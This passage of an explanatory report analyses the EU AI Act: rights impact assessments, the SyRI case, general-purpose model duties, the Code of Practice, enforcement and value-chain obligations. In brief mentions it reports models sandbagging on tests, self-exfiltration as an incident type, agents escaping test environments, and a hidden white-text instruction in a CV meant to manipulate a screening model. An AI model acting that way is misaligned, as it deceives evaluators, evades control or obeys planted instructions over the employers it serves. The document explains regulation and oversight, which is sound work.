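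Several guides aim to help organisations assess effects on fundamental rights. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by the civil-society organisation ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, leads public authorities through five phases. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) advises EU-funded researchers but is not official guidance. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), the Commission's method rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on four levels. It uses no numerical scores and doesn't average across rights, so good results for other rights can't hide a serious threat to one.

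### Rights bodies, complaints and explanations

Article 77 lets public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, obtain the documents the Act requires companies to keep. Originally, they could demand these directly from a provider or deployer. Under the Omnibus, they must ask the market surveillance authority, which has to obtain the documents if necessary and grant access without undue delay. If the documents are not enough to establish a breach, the rights body can ask the same authority to organise a technical test of the system.

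The new procedure gives a small equality body a partner with stronger investigative powers and requires the two to cooperate. But it also makes access depend on authorities that some member states were late to set up. Rights bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question companies directly, though FRA warns that they may lack the staff to use it. In April 2025, the European network of national human rights institutions (ENNHRI, 2025) noted that some states had missed the deadline for naming their rights bodies.

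Under Article 85, anyone who suspects a breach of the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the complainant has no right to a decision. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a complainant can go to court if the data protection authority does not report on progress or the outcome within three months. The AI Office can use its powers over the systems it supervises on the basis of a complaint alone, even before it opens a formal investigation.

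Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation if a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 26 will also require deployers to tell people when an Annex III system is used to make or support decisions about them. From December 2027, a job applicant rejected with the help of such a system should therefore at least learn that it was used.

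The employer might explain that the software ranked her 212th, mainly because of a two-year gap in her CV. She still wouldn't know whether it had marked down women in general. To find out, she would need data on the other applicants, which she could get only with help from a rights body or a court.

### Data-protection and equality law

These two bodies of law already apply, whether or not a system is high-risk. Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits, with some exceptions, fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A company therefore can't always escape the rule by having an employee sign the refusal. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court added that people can demand an explanation of how the company used their data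 to reach the result.

Equality law can make an organisation produce evidence that a complainant couldn't obtain. In 2022 a Black student in Amsterdam complained that exam-monitoring software had trouble detecting her face. That December, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that her evidence suggested discrimination, so the university had to disprove it. The university analysed its log data, and in October 2023 the institute concluded that the software had not disadvantaged her. But the student had seen the problem on her own screen, whereas a rejected job applicant can't see how hiring software treated them.

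Lewis and colleagues argue that most rights in the EU Charter have no direct effect, which means people can't rely on them in court without more specific legislation. Privacy and non-discrimination have such legislation, but someone with a complaint about freedom of expression, for example, has less to rely on outside the AI Act.

### The SyRI case

SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a Dutch system for detecting benefit, tax and labour fraud. Under rules in force since 2014, municipalities and agencies such as the tax authority could ask the social affairs ministry to use it on a particular neighbourhood. The system combined government files in 17 categories, including housing, education, debts and benefits, and compared them with a secret risk model. After a further review, the ministry sent the participating agencies reports on people it considered worth investigating, without notifying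 those people.

Several civil-society organisations sued the state, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. A state may interfere with that right only if the law provides for it and the interference is necessary in a democratic society for an aim such as the country's economic well-being.

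The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but held that the legislation did not strike a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion, because the use of SyRI was not transparent or verifiable enough. The state had disclosed neither the risk model nor its indicators, so nobody could check why SyRI had flagged a person or rule out discrimination. The possibility of discrimination worried the court because the state had used SyRI only in so-called problem neighbourhoods. The court did not rely on an error rate to reach its conclusion. The government did not appeal.

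If the ministry launched SyRI under today's rules, people could dispute whether it was AI. The state told the court that SyRI only compared files against fixed indicators and did not learn by itself. The Commission's guidelines exclude some simpler methods from the Act's definition of AI, and FRA objects that simple systems can also harm people's rights. If SyRI counted as ordinary software, Articles 27, 77, 85 and 86 would not protect the people it flagged.

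If SyRI counted as AI, the ban on social scoring might apply. The Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices give the example of a welfare agency that estimates how likely fraud is from facts with no apparent connection to fraud, such as a spouse's nationality. An authority or court could stop such a system at any time. But someone would have to show which facts SyRI used, and the state kept those secret.

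Otherwise SyRI would probably be a high-risk system for decisions on public benefits. As its developer, the ministry would assess conformity itself. Before the first search, the agencies using it would have to assess its impact on rights and publish a summary, unless an exception for law enforcement applied. This impact assessment would probably have raised the problem first, but the organisations that wanted the system would have carried it out, and no outsider could have vetoed the system. In 2014 the Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on legislation, warned that hardly any personal data fell outside the list, but the government went ahead anyway.

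Of the protections that involve an outsider, the GDPR would take effect earliest, because the data protection authority could prohibit the processing before it began. But the authority would first have to learn of the risk, either from the ministry or through its own inquiries. The GDPR already applied during SyRI's last years, yet it was a lawsuit that ended the system. Today the campaigners could find the agencies' summaries in the EU database and sue sooner, but they would probably still have to take the initiative.

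### A method that starts from rights

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, takes a different approach. In November 2024 its committee on AI adopted HUDERIA, a non-binding method for assessing the risks of AI systems to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has four parts:

1. **Context-based risk analysis:** the organisation examines where and how it would use the system, identifies the rights at stake, and decides whether AI is appropriate at all.
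2. **Stakeholder engagement:** it involves the people the system may affect.
3. **Risk and impact assessment:** it rates each possible harm by its gravity, the number of people affected, whether the harm is reversible, and its probability.
4. **Mitigation plan:** it tries first to avoid the harm, then to reduce it, and finally to repair or compensate for it.

Under HUDERIA, the organisation repeats the assessment as the system or its surroundings change. Conformity assessment begins with a product and its intended purpose, and even Article 27 takes the deployer's plan to use the product as given. Under HUDERIA, the Dutch ministry would have had to ask at the outset whether it should link these files, and to hear from residents of the neighbourhoods it meant to search. It would also have considered whether it could undo the harm. A family that loses its home during a mistaken fraud investigation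 may not get it back, even after the agency closes the case.

HUDERIA shares some of the AI Act's weaknesses, since organisations still assess themselves and may underrate the harm. The EU has signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which requires its parties to assess and mitigate such risks, but no one has to use HUDERIA to do so.

### What remains uncovered

The largest gap in Article 27 concerns private deployers. A private company that buys recruitment software must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and inform applicants, but unlike a town hall using the same software, it doesn't have to assess the effect on applicants' rights. The company will probably need a data protection impact assessment, because the software profiles people, but these tend to focus on privacy. None of the employment interviewees in FRA's study mentioned the freedom to choose an occupation.

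The second gap is that nobody outside the deployer has to approve the assessment. Requiring approval for every system would overwhelm the authorities and delay harmless uses. A narrower rule, modelled on the GDPR's prior consultation, would send an authority only the cases where the deployer admits that a high risk remains. This would rely on deployers being honest, so the authority would also need to check a sample of the other assessments.

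The Act also doesn't require deployers to consult the people affected. A recital says only that deployers could involve those people's representatives, independent experts and civil-society organisations. The GDPR goes slightly further by requiring organisations to seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate". The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a combined form from Catalonia, has a separate item for the opinion of those affected. Amsterdam could ask the Participation Council about Smart Check, but Article 27 does not require a city without such a body to create one.

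## What rules apply to general-purpose models instead?

Articles 51 to 56 of the AI Act set separate rules for general-purpose models. Under these rules, a developer can release a large language model in the EU without a CE mark, a notified body's assessment or official approval. Every provider has to document its model and respect copyright. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce the large-scale risks those models create. The Commission's AI Office supervises all of these providers.

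### How the models got a chapter of their own

The Commission's 2021 proposal set duties according to an AI system's intended purpose. This works for recruitment software, but a language model has no single purpose, since customers may use it to write poems, correct code or sort job applications.

The Council first tried to fit general-purpose AI into conformity assessment. Its position, adopted in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, would have required providers whose systems could serve a high-risk purpose to assess their own compliance through internal control, sign a declaration of conformity and affix a CE mark. The Commission would first have had to adapt the requirements in a further act, and providers could have avoided them by excluding all high-risk uses in their instructions.

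In June 2023 Parliament proposed a separate list of duties for what it called foundation models. Providers would have had to test their models with the help of independent experts, reduce foreseeable risks and register the models in the EU database, but the models would not have needed a CE mark. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead, at first without penalties. France and Germany were home to Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, two of Europe's best-known model developers.

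The December 2023 deal combined the last two positions and dropped the Council's CE mark. The law sets binding duties, with extra ones for the most capable models, and a code of practice supplies the detail.

### Duties for every provider

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to perform many different tasks. The Commission's guidelines add a rough test, which *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) summarises. A model normally qualifies if it was trained with at least 10^23 arithmetic operations and can produce language, or images or video from text. A smaller model can still qualify if it is general enough, and a larger one may not if it does only one job, such as forecasting the weather.

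Article 53 requires providers of these models to:

- document how they trained and tested the model, and give the file to the authorities on request
- give companies that build systems on the model the information they need
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for authors who have opted out of data mining
- publish a summary of the training content, using a template from the AI Office

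Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

### Which models pose a systemic risk?

The Act reserves its strictest rules for models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second without interruption, would take just under 12 days to do that many.

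A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that it will. It can argue that the model's particular characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk (Taylor Wessing, *Obligations on GPAI providers*). If the Commission rejects the argument, the strict rules apply.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the criteria, which include the model's size, its training data and its reach in the EU market. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market.

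Training computation is a convenient measure because developers can estimate it before training, when there is no finished model to test. But better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same amount of computation, so a fixed threshold becomes a worse guide each year. The Act therefore requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary. The consolidated text of July 2026, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, still contains the original figure.

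Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply.

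### From framework to risk estimate

Article 55 is as vague as the requirements for high-risk systems. The detail is in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments.

Suppose a company is developing a new language model. It starts by writing a framework that explains how it manages systemic risk across its models. In the framework, the company defines risk tiers and the safeguards it will need at each one, and estimates when a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far. It must also state whether and how governments or other outsiders can influence a decision to release. The company gives the AI Office an unredacted copy and reviews the framework at least once a year.

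Next, the company identifies the model's risks. It must always consider four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over the model
- help with large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions

The company must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code's examples include discrimination and privacy. However, a risk is systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. If the company finds that its model ranks women's job applications lower than men's, it could argue that the risk is not systemic because much weaker models do the same. That reading is plausible, and it would leave this kind of bias mainly to the rules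 on high-risk systems.

The company then analyses each risk it has identified. For biological weapons, it might test whether the model can answer expert questions about pathogens or whether it helps untrained people do laboratory work better. The tests must bring out the model's full ability, so the testers need at least the skill and tools of a realistic attacker. The testers must also guard against a model that deliberately performs badly because it recognises a test. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations.

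The company uses these results and other evidence to estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".

### Who sets the acceptable level?

The company defines the tiers, decides how much risk it will accept and applies its own criteria to the model. The code requires the tiers to be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be above the model's current level. The company must justify its criteria and include a safety margin for uncertainty. It may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable.

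The code leaves companies a lot of discretion. Suppose two companies both decide that a model would be too dangerous to release without further safeguards if it enabled 20% of untrained people to complete a certain laboratory task. Each company tests its model on 100 people, and 17 succeed in each test, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 26%. The first company wants a wide margin and holds back its model because the result is above its limit of 12%. The second sets its limit at 18% and releases its model. Both could follow the code if they gave reasons for their margins. They could also have chosen different thresholds or tasks.

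The toy standard, by contrast, fixes the size of the test cylinder for everyone. The difference is partly justified, because nobody has an agreed test for the risk that a language model will help start an epidemic. A number written into the code in 2025 might have been obsolete within a year. Letting companies set their own criteria also shows which methods work. But a company that holds its model back may lose customers to a competitor with looser criteria, while most of the people at risk from a mistake are not its customers.

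The main check on the company's criteria is the AI Office, which can read the company's reasons for them and compare the criteria with those of other companies. The comparison should reveal whether one company's tiers are much laxer than the rest, but it won't reveal whether all the companies' tiers are too lax.

### Safeguards, reports and outside testers

If the risk is too high, the company must reduce it and assess the model again. It might remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or give access only to customers it has vetted. The safeguards have to withstand attempts to trick or retrain the model.

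The company must also protect the model itself, at least against a group comparable to ten experienced hackers working for several months with a budget of up to €1 million. This duty doesn't apply if a more capable model is already free for anyone to download.

By the time the company releases the model, it must send the AI Office a model report. The report explains why the remaining risks are acceptable, under what conditions that would stop being true, and how the company reached its decision. It also contains all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, so the AI Office can see some of the raw evidence as well as the company's summary. If the company acts in good faith, it may send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 working days later.

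The AI Office receives this report without asking, whereas a provider of recruitment software only has to share its technical file if an authority requests it. But the company can release the model without waiting for an answer, so millions of people may already be using it when officials start reading. For its most capable models, the company must normally update the report at least every six months.

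External evaluators must also test the model before release. They must be financially and operationally independent of the company and have expertise in the risk in question. However, the company chooses them, and they don't issue certificates and can't stop a release. The code exempts a company from using outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the company must account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

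Outside scrutiny should continue after release. The company must give a suitable number of independent researchers free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the company has already shown a similar model to be safe. It may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay their publications by more than 30 working days.

If something goes wrong, the deadline for a first report to the AI Office depends on the harm:

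| What the model contributed to | Deadline after the company learns of its involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of secure storage | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

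The company then reports at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that. The code treats a breach of rights law as a reportable incident, as the AI Act does for high-risk systems, even if the company never listed the breach as a systemic risk. This covers some harms that the narrow definition of systemic risk leaves out, though only after they have happened.

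### Who signed the code?

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others develop smaller models, for which the safety chapter is irrelevant.

xAI signed only the code's safety chapter, so it must find another way to show that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer has signed, although Chinese companies produce some of the most capable downloadable models.

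A provider that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the law. Under Article 55, a provider that follows neither the code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means". According to the Commission's guidelines, such providers can expect more requests for information, because the AI Office knows less about how they work. They also have to explain their methods in full, as a toymaker does if it doesn't follow the toy standard.

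### What is the code worth in law?

The code does much the same job as a harmonised standard, but its legal effect is weaker. According to recital 41 of the EU's Omnibus, codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". By the code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The Omnibus also abolished the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act and give it general validity across the EU. The Commission must instead assess whether a code is adequate and publish the result. It has already called this code an adequate voluntary tool, and providers may rely on a code assessed as adequate to show that they comply.

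The difference would matter if the AI Office decided that a signatory's limit for biological risk was too loose. If the company had followed a cited standard that allowed the limit, the AI Office would have to overcome the presumption, perhaps by challenging the standard. Because the company followed a code instead, the AI Office could find a breach of Article 55 directly. The company would reply that the Commission had called the code adequate, and a court might be reluctant to uphold a fine for following it. But this defence would be weak if the company had chosen the limit itself, since the code only required it to choose an appropriate one.

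Providers that followed harmonised standards for general-purpose models would be presumed to meet the obligations those standards cover, but according to the European Parliament's research service, the Commission had not requested any such standards by October 2026. The Commission points providers to the code of practice instead. Standards would give providers more legal certainty, but CEN and CENELEC have spent years on the standards for high-risk systems and would face the same unsettled science as the drafters of the code.

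### What the AI Office can do

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 were in force for a year before the Commission could punish anyone for ignoring them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to use the following powers, which it exercises through the AI Office:

- **Information (Article 91):** it can demand documents and explanations from a provider.
- **Evaluation (Article 92):** if the information is insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model's source code.
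- **Measures (Article 93):** it can require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- **Fines (Article 101):** it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The percentage becomes the higher limit once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission must hear the provider before fining it, and it takes commitments under a code of practice into account when it sets the amount. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

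The first known use of these powers came in October 2026, when the Commission sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after AI agents had escaped from their test environments. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations may follow.

Articles 91 to 93 give AI Office officials no right to enter a company's premises, copy its records or question its staff when they investigate a general-purpose model. The Omnibus gives them these powers, at premises in the EU, when the AI Office supervises an AI system that a company has built on its own model. An inspection could show whether a company had run a test it omitted from its report, which is hard to discover from documents that the company selects. But extending the premises power to models would achieve less than it might seem, because it covers only sites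 in the EU and most leading developers do their main work in the United States or China.

Officials also need the time and skill to use their powers. In 2025 the Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff, but many of them work on research funding, innovation and industrial policy rather than supervision. The Omnibus gives the AI Office more systems to supervise and requires the EU to allocate it "adequate resources", including enough permanent technical experts. But this applies "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the annual budget still determines how many people the Office can hire. The Office also competes for experts with the companies it supervises, which can pay far more.

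A scientific panel of experts who are independent of AI providers is supposed to compensate for some of this. The panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert, with reasons, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The Commission may then investigate the model or designate it as systemic-risk, but it doesn't have to. The panel is most useful for models whose providers have not notified the Commission, because the AI Office may know little about them.

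Companies that build systems on someone else's model can also complain to the Commission if they think its provider has broken the rules. The Commission opened a channel for these complaints on 31 July 2026, two days before its enforcement powers began.

### Which parts of product law survive?

The table compares the rules for high-risk systems with those for models that pose a systemic risk.

| Element of product law | High-risk systems | Models with systemic risk |
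|---|---|---|
| General requirements in the law | Articles 8 to 15 | Article 55 |
| Intended purpose as the starting point | Yes | No |
| Detailed rules that providers may choose to follow | Harmonised standards, with a presumption of conformity | Code of Practice, without one |
| Assessment by the provider | Before sale, under Annex VI | Before release and throughout the model's life |
| Outside assessment | Notified body for some systems, which can refuse a certificate | Evaluators under the code, who cannot block a release |
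| File for the authorities | Available on request | Model report sent to the AI Office |
| Declaration of conformity and CE mark | Yes | No |
| Serious incident reports | Yes | Yes |
| Supervision after sale | Mostly national authorities | AI Office |
| Power to order a withdrawal | Yes | Yes |

Several entries in the last column depend on the code. Article 55 itself requires evaluation and mitigation, but it mentions neither outside evaluators nor a model report on the day of release. A provider that has not signed the code could argue that its own staff have tested the model well enough. The AI Office could disagree, but it would first have to ask for the evidence that signatories send it routinely.

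## What happens when a high-risk system is built on someone else's model?

Suppose a twelve-person firm sells CV-screening software that uses a large language model rented from a much bigger company. The software sends the model a job description, CVs and instructions, and the model returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. The bigger company is responsible for the model under the rules for general-purpose models. But the firm sells the tool for a use listed in Annex III, so it is the provider of a high-risk system and must certify through internal control that the tool meets every requirement, including those that depend on the model.

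### What the firm can't find out

The table compares what the firm and the model's maker each know about the data quality that Article 10 requires and the accuracy and robustness that Article 15 requires.

| What the firm must establish | What it can find out itself | What only the maker knows |
|---|---|---|
| The data are suitable (Article 10) | The origin and balance of its own test CVs | What the model learned from, and how the maker filtered it |
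| The tool is accurate (Article 15) | Error rates on its test CVs, by sex or age | Whether the model saw those CVs during training |
| The tool is robust (Article 15) | Whether the tricks it thinks of work | Weaknesses that the maker's testers and other customers found |
| The tool stays accurate and robust (Article 15) | Results on the day of the test | When the model will change, and how |

If the firm took its test CVs from a public collection, the model may have seen them during training, in which case a good score would partly measure memorization. Robustness also includes resistance to manipulation. An applicant could hide an instruction to rank her first in white text on a white page. The model's maker has probably tested such tricks and knows which ones still work.

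It is unclear whether Article 10 covers the model's training data. If a provider develops a system without techniques that involve training AI models, the article applies only to the testing data. A provider that only writes instructions for a finished model could argue that it trains nothing. The counterargument is that its system clearly depends on a trained model, and that the narrower rule suits older software built from hand-written rules. If the provider won, nobody would have to check the model's training data against Article 10, because the article doesn't bind makers of general-purpose models.

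### What the maker must hand over

Article 53 already requires the maker to provide the firm with documentation on the model's capabilities and limits, its permitted uses, how to connect it to other software, and the type and origin of the training data. Companies that signed the transparency chapter of the Code of Practice have also promised to answer further questions, normally within 14 days. However, the documentation describes the model in general, and the maker may never have tested how well it ranks shop assistants. The maker must describe its methods for detecting bias in the training data in a fuller file, but only the authorities can request that file.

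Article 25 will add to these rights, but only from 2 December 2027, when the high-risk rules start for Annex III uses. A firm that wants to be ready on that day has to negotiate for the information earlier.

Under Article 25(4), the firm and the maker must specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply fully. The original paragraph did not list models among the things a supplier might provide. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* that parliamentary officials had provisionally agreed in March 2026 to extend the cooperation duties to makers of general-purpose models and to make breaches punishable. The final Omnibus names AI models in Article 25(4) and sets the same maximum fines for breaches as for breaches of a provider's other high-risk duties. The duty binds both sides, so an authority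 could also fine the firm for having no agreement.

A twelve-person firm has little power to negotiate with a company that offers everyone the same terms. The AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms, which would help. The Act also leaves open how much information the firm can ask for. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) proposes that a request should count only if the firm needs the information for a specific duty, and that the firm may ask for more when the supplier's product has a greater effect on the risk. The paper is part of a series by the think tank CERRE, which Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported, and its limits would suit large suppliers. But in this case they would also help the firm, because the model does nearly all the ranking.

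If the firm rents the model through a cloud service, it may have no contract with the maker. Schnurr would have the information follow the existing contracts, with the cloud company asking the maker and passing on the answer. This is practical, but Article 25(4) covers only the firm and its suppliers, and does not settle what the maker owes the cloud company. A similar problem arises when the firm downloads a free model. Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools but not of general-purpose models, so the maker has to sign an agreement with a firm it may never have heard of.

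### The maker's way out

The firm has a stronger claim if it builds on a finished general-purpose system, such as a chat assistant, instead of the bare model. In turning the assistant into a recruitment tool, it changes the purpose of an existing system, and Article 25(2) then obliges the assistant's provider to cooperate. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, this includes, where relevant:

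- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

The same company may sell the model and the assistant through similar interfaces, but only the assistant comes with this list.

The assistant's provider can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. *Article 25* on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows that this exception originally mentioned only the duty to hand over documentation. The new version also mentions the duty to cooperate, which leaves less room for dispute.

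Article 25(4) contains no such exception for suppliers of models. Schnurr would allow one, unless the supplier's marketing or other circumstances show that it knew of the high-risk use and accepted it. The argument for the exception is that a company with millions of customers can't know what each of them builds. If it owed all of them help with high-risk compliance, it might raise its prices or refuse to supply such tools.

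A model's maker can exclude high-risk use with one sentence in its terms of use. A firm that builds a high-risk tool on the model anyway breaks its contract and remains responsible for the tool, but the people who understand the model no longer have to help. A maker could also exclude high-risk use by others while selling its own recruitment software. Competition law might stop a dominant company from doing this, but nothing in Article 25 would.

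Makers can also withhold information as trade secrets, but this does not excuse the firm. If a national authority investigates the tool and can't obtain information about the model, it can ask the AI Office to enforce access. The AI Office must then pass on the relevant information within 30 days. The authority could therefore find the tool non-compliant because of a fault in the model that the maker didn't disclose when the firm asked for information.

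### When does the firm become a model provider?

Suppose the firm trains the model further on 100,000 CVs and the hiring decisions that followed. This fine-tuning removes some of the doubt about Article 10, because the firm now has its own training data, which must meet that article's criteria. It may also make the firm the provider of a new general-purpose model.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies a general-purpose AI model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the modification must take more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the firm can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other.

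The firm will be far below these limits. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment. If a CV has 1,000 tokens, the firm trains on the whole set ten times and the model has a trillion parameters, the fine-tuning takes 6 × 10^21 operations. If the maker used 3 × 10^25 operations, the limit is 10^25, over 1,600 times as much.

A firm that exceeded the limit would have to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model posed a systemic risk, the firm would also have to notify the Commission and to assess and reduce that risk.

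The amount of computation used to fine-tune a model is a poor measure of what the model has learned. If the managers behind the 100,000 decisions underrated women, fine-tuning on those decisions could teach the model to do the same with a tiny fraction of the original computation. This weakness in the test matters little here, because the firm is already responsible for the tool as a high-risk system. It would matter more if the firm released the altered model for others to build on.

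An employer could even become a provider without any technical work. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a company that licenses a chat assistant for all its staff. Recruiters rank the candidates themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some use it to compare candidates. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this turns the assistant into a high-risk system and the employer into its provider. If it does, many ordinary employers would have to carry out conformity assessments, but if it does not, an employer could avoid the rules for recruitment software by using a general assistant for the same job.

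### When the model changes

In March the firm tests its tool, which shortlists 82% of qualified men and 80% of qualified women, and signs the declaration of conformity. In June the maker replaces the model with a newer version under the same name, and the tool then shortlists 88% of qualified men and 76% of qualified women. If the two groups are equally large, the tool now shortlists slightly more qualified applicants overall (82%, up from 81%), but the gap between men and women has grown from 2 to 12 percentage points. The firm hasn't changed its own software, but its technical file no longer describes the tool employers are using.

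Under Article 43(4), the firm must repeat its assessment if the update is a *substantial modification*. The Act defines this as a change after launch that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or changes the intended purpose. The June update probably qualifies if the firm did not plan for it, because a 12-point gap concerns both accuracy and bias. The maker, however, has not put a new model on the market, because the Commission's guidelines treat every later version it develops from the same main training run as the same model.

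It is also unclear who has modified a high-risk system when the maker of the underlying model changes that model. Under Article 25(1), a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. Read literally, this could make the model's maker the provider of a recruitment tool it has never seen. A court would probably resist that reading, since the maker changed its own model and not the firm's product. The firm that built the tool would then have to reassess it because of a decision it had no part in and may not have known about.

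The firm can partly protect itself by staying on a fixed version of the model, which some makers allow at least until they retire that version. It can also rerun the same test CVs regularly and state in its file that it will accept a new version only if the results stay within set limits. An update within those limits is arguably a planned change, but a firm that assesses itself could set limits so wide that no update would exceed them. Article 25 doesn't expressly require makers to announce updates in advance. But a firm can hardly keep its tool consistently accurate without such notice, so it has a good case for requiring it in the written agreement.

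An update by the model's maker could also end the exemption for systems launched before 2 December 2027. If the new model counts as a significant change of design, the system would come under the full rules at a time the firm that built it did not choose.

Schnurr suggests that official guidance should list examples of changes that do and don't count as substantial, as guidance for medical-device software already does. The AI Office was working on guidelines when the paper appeared in June 2026.

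CERRE (2025) goes further, arguing that it makes sense to put one company in charge of compliance before sale, but that fixed roles become counterproductive afterwards, when unforeseen harms appear. It recommends extending accountability across the whole chain. The June update supports this, because only the model's maker could have warned anyone. But if several companies share responsibility, each can blame the others, and a rejected applicant is better off with one company that is clearly responsible.

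### Who supervises the tool?

A national market surveillance authority supervises the twelve-person firm. If the model's maker sold the same tool, the AI Office would supervise it instead. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems* reproduces the original article, which gave the AI Office powers over systems that a company builds on its own model. The Omnibus made these powers exclusive to the AI Office and extended them to cases where the model and the system come from different companies in the same group. They also cover any system within a very large online platform or search engine, so the small firm would come under the AI Office if a very large job-search platform built the tool into its service.

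The European Commission's *Article 75* lists the exceptions for systems built on a company's own model. National authorities continue to supervise AI in Annex I products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, as well as certain systems from police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. They also supervise employers that use a system built on its provider's own model, unless the employer belongs to the provider's group. A job applicant's complaint about such a system could therefore involve the AI Office for the software and a national authority for the employer's use of it.

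EU legislators justify the arrangement on grounds of coherence and the reach of these systems. The AI Office already supervises the models, so it can trace a biased ranking back to its source without asking another authority for the file. One investigation can also replace several national ones. For platforms, the Commission already enforces the Digital Services Act, but the gain is limited because officials need the company's agreement to use information obtained under one law to enforce the other.

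The AI Office's responsibility for outside assessments would matter if the maker sold its own face-identification software. The maker would apply to the Commission, which can immediately take the work away from a notified body that performs badly. The maker would still pay the body but apparently no longer choose it, which removes one reason for the body to be lenient, much as random assignment did for the auditors in Gujarat. However, because the body acts on the Commission's behalf, the AI Office would have to investigate a failure in its own procedure if the body certified a faulty system.

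The strongest objection to exclusive competence is that no other authority can step in. The AI Office has limited staff, and it belongs to the Commission, which also promotes European AI and negotiates trade with the countries where most large model makers are based. A national authority that suspects a breach can only send a reasoned request, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. Who has the power to investigate also depends on ownership rather than risk. If the model's maker bought the twelve-person firm, the firm's national authority would lose the power to investigate the tool, even though the software and the applicants had not changed.

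## Could frontier models be put through conformity assessment?

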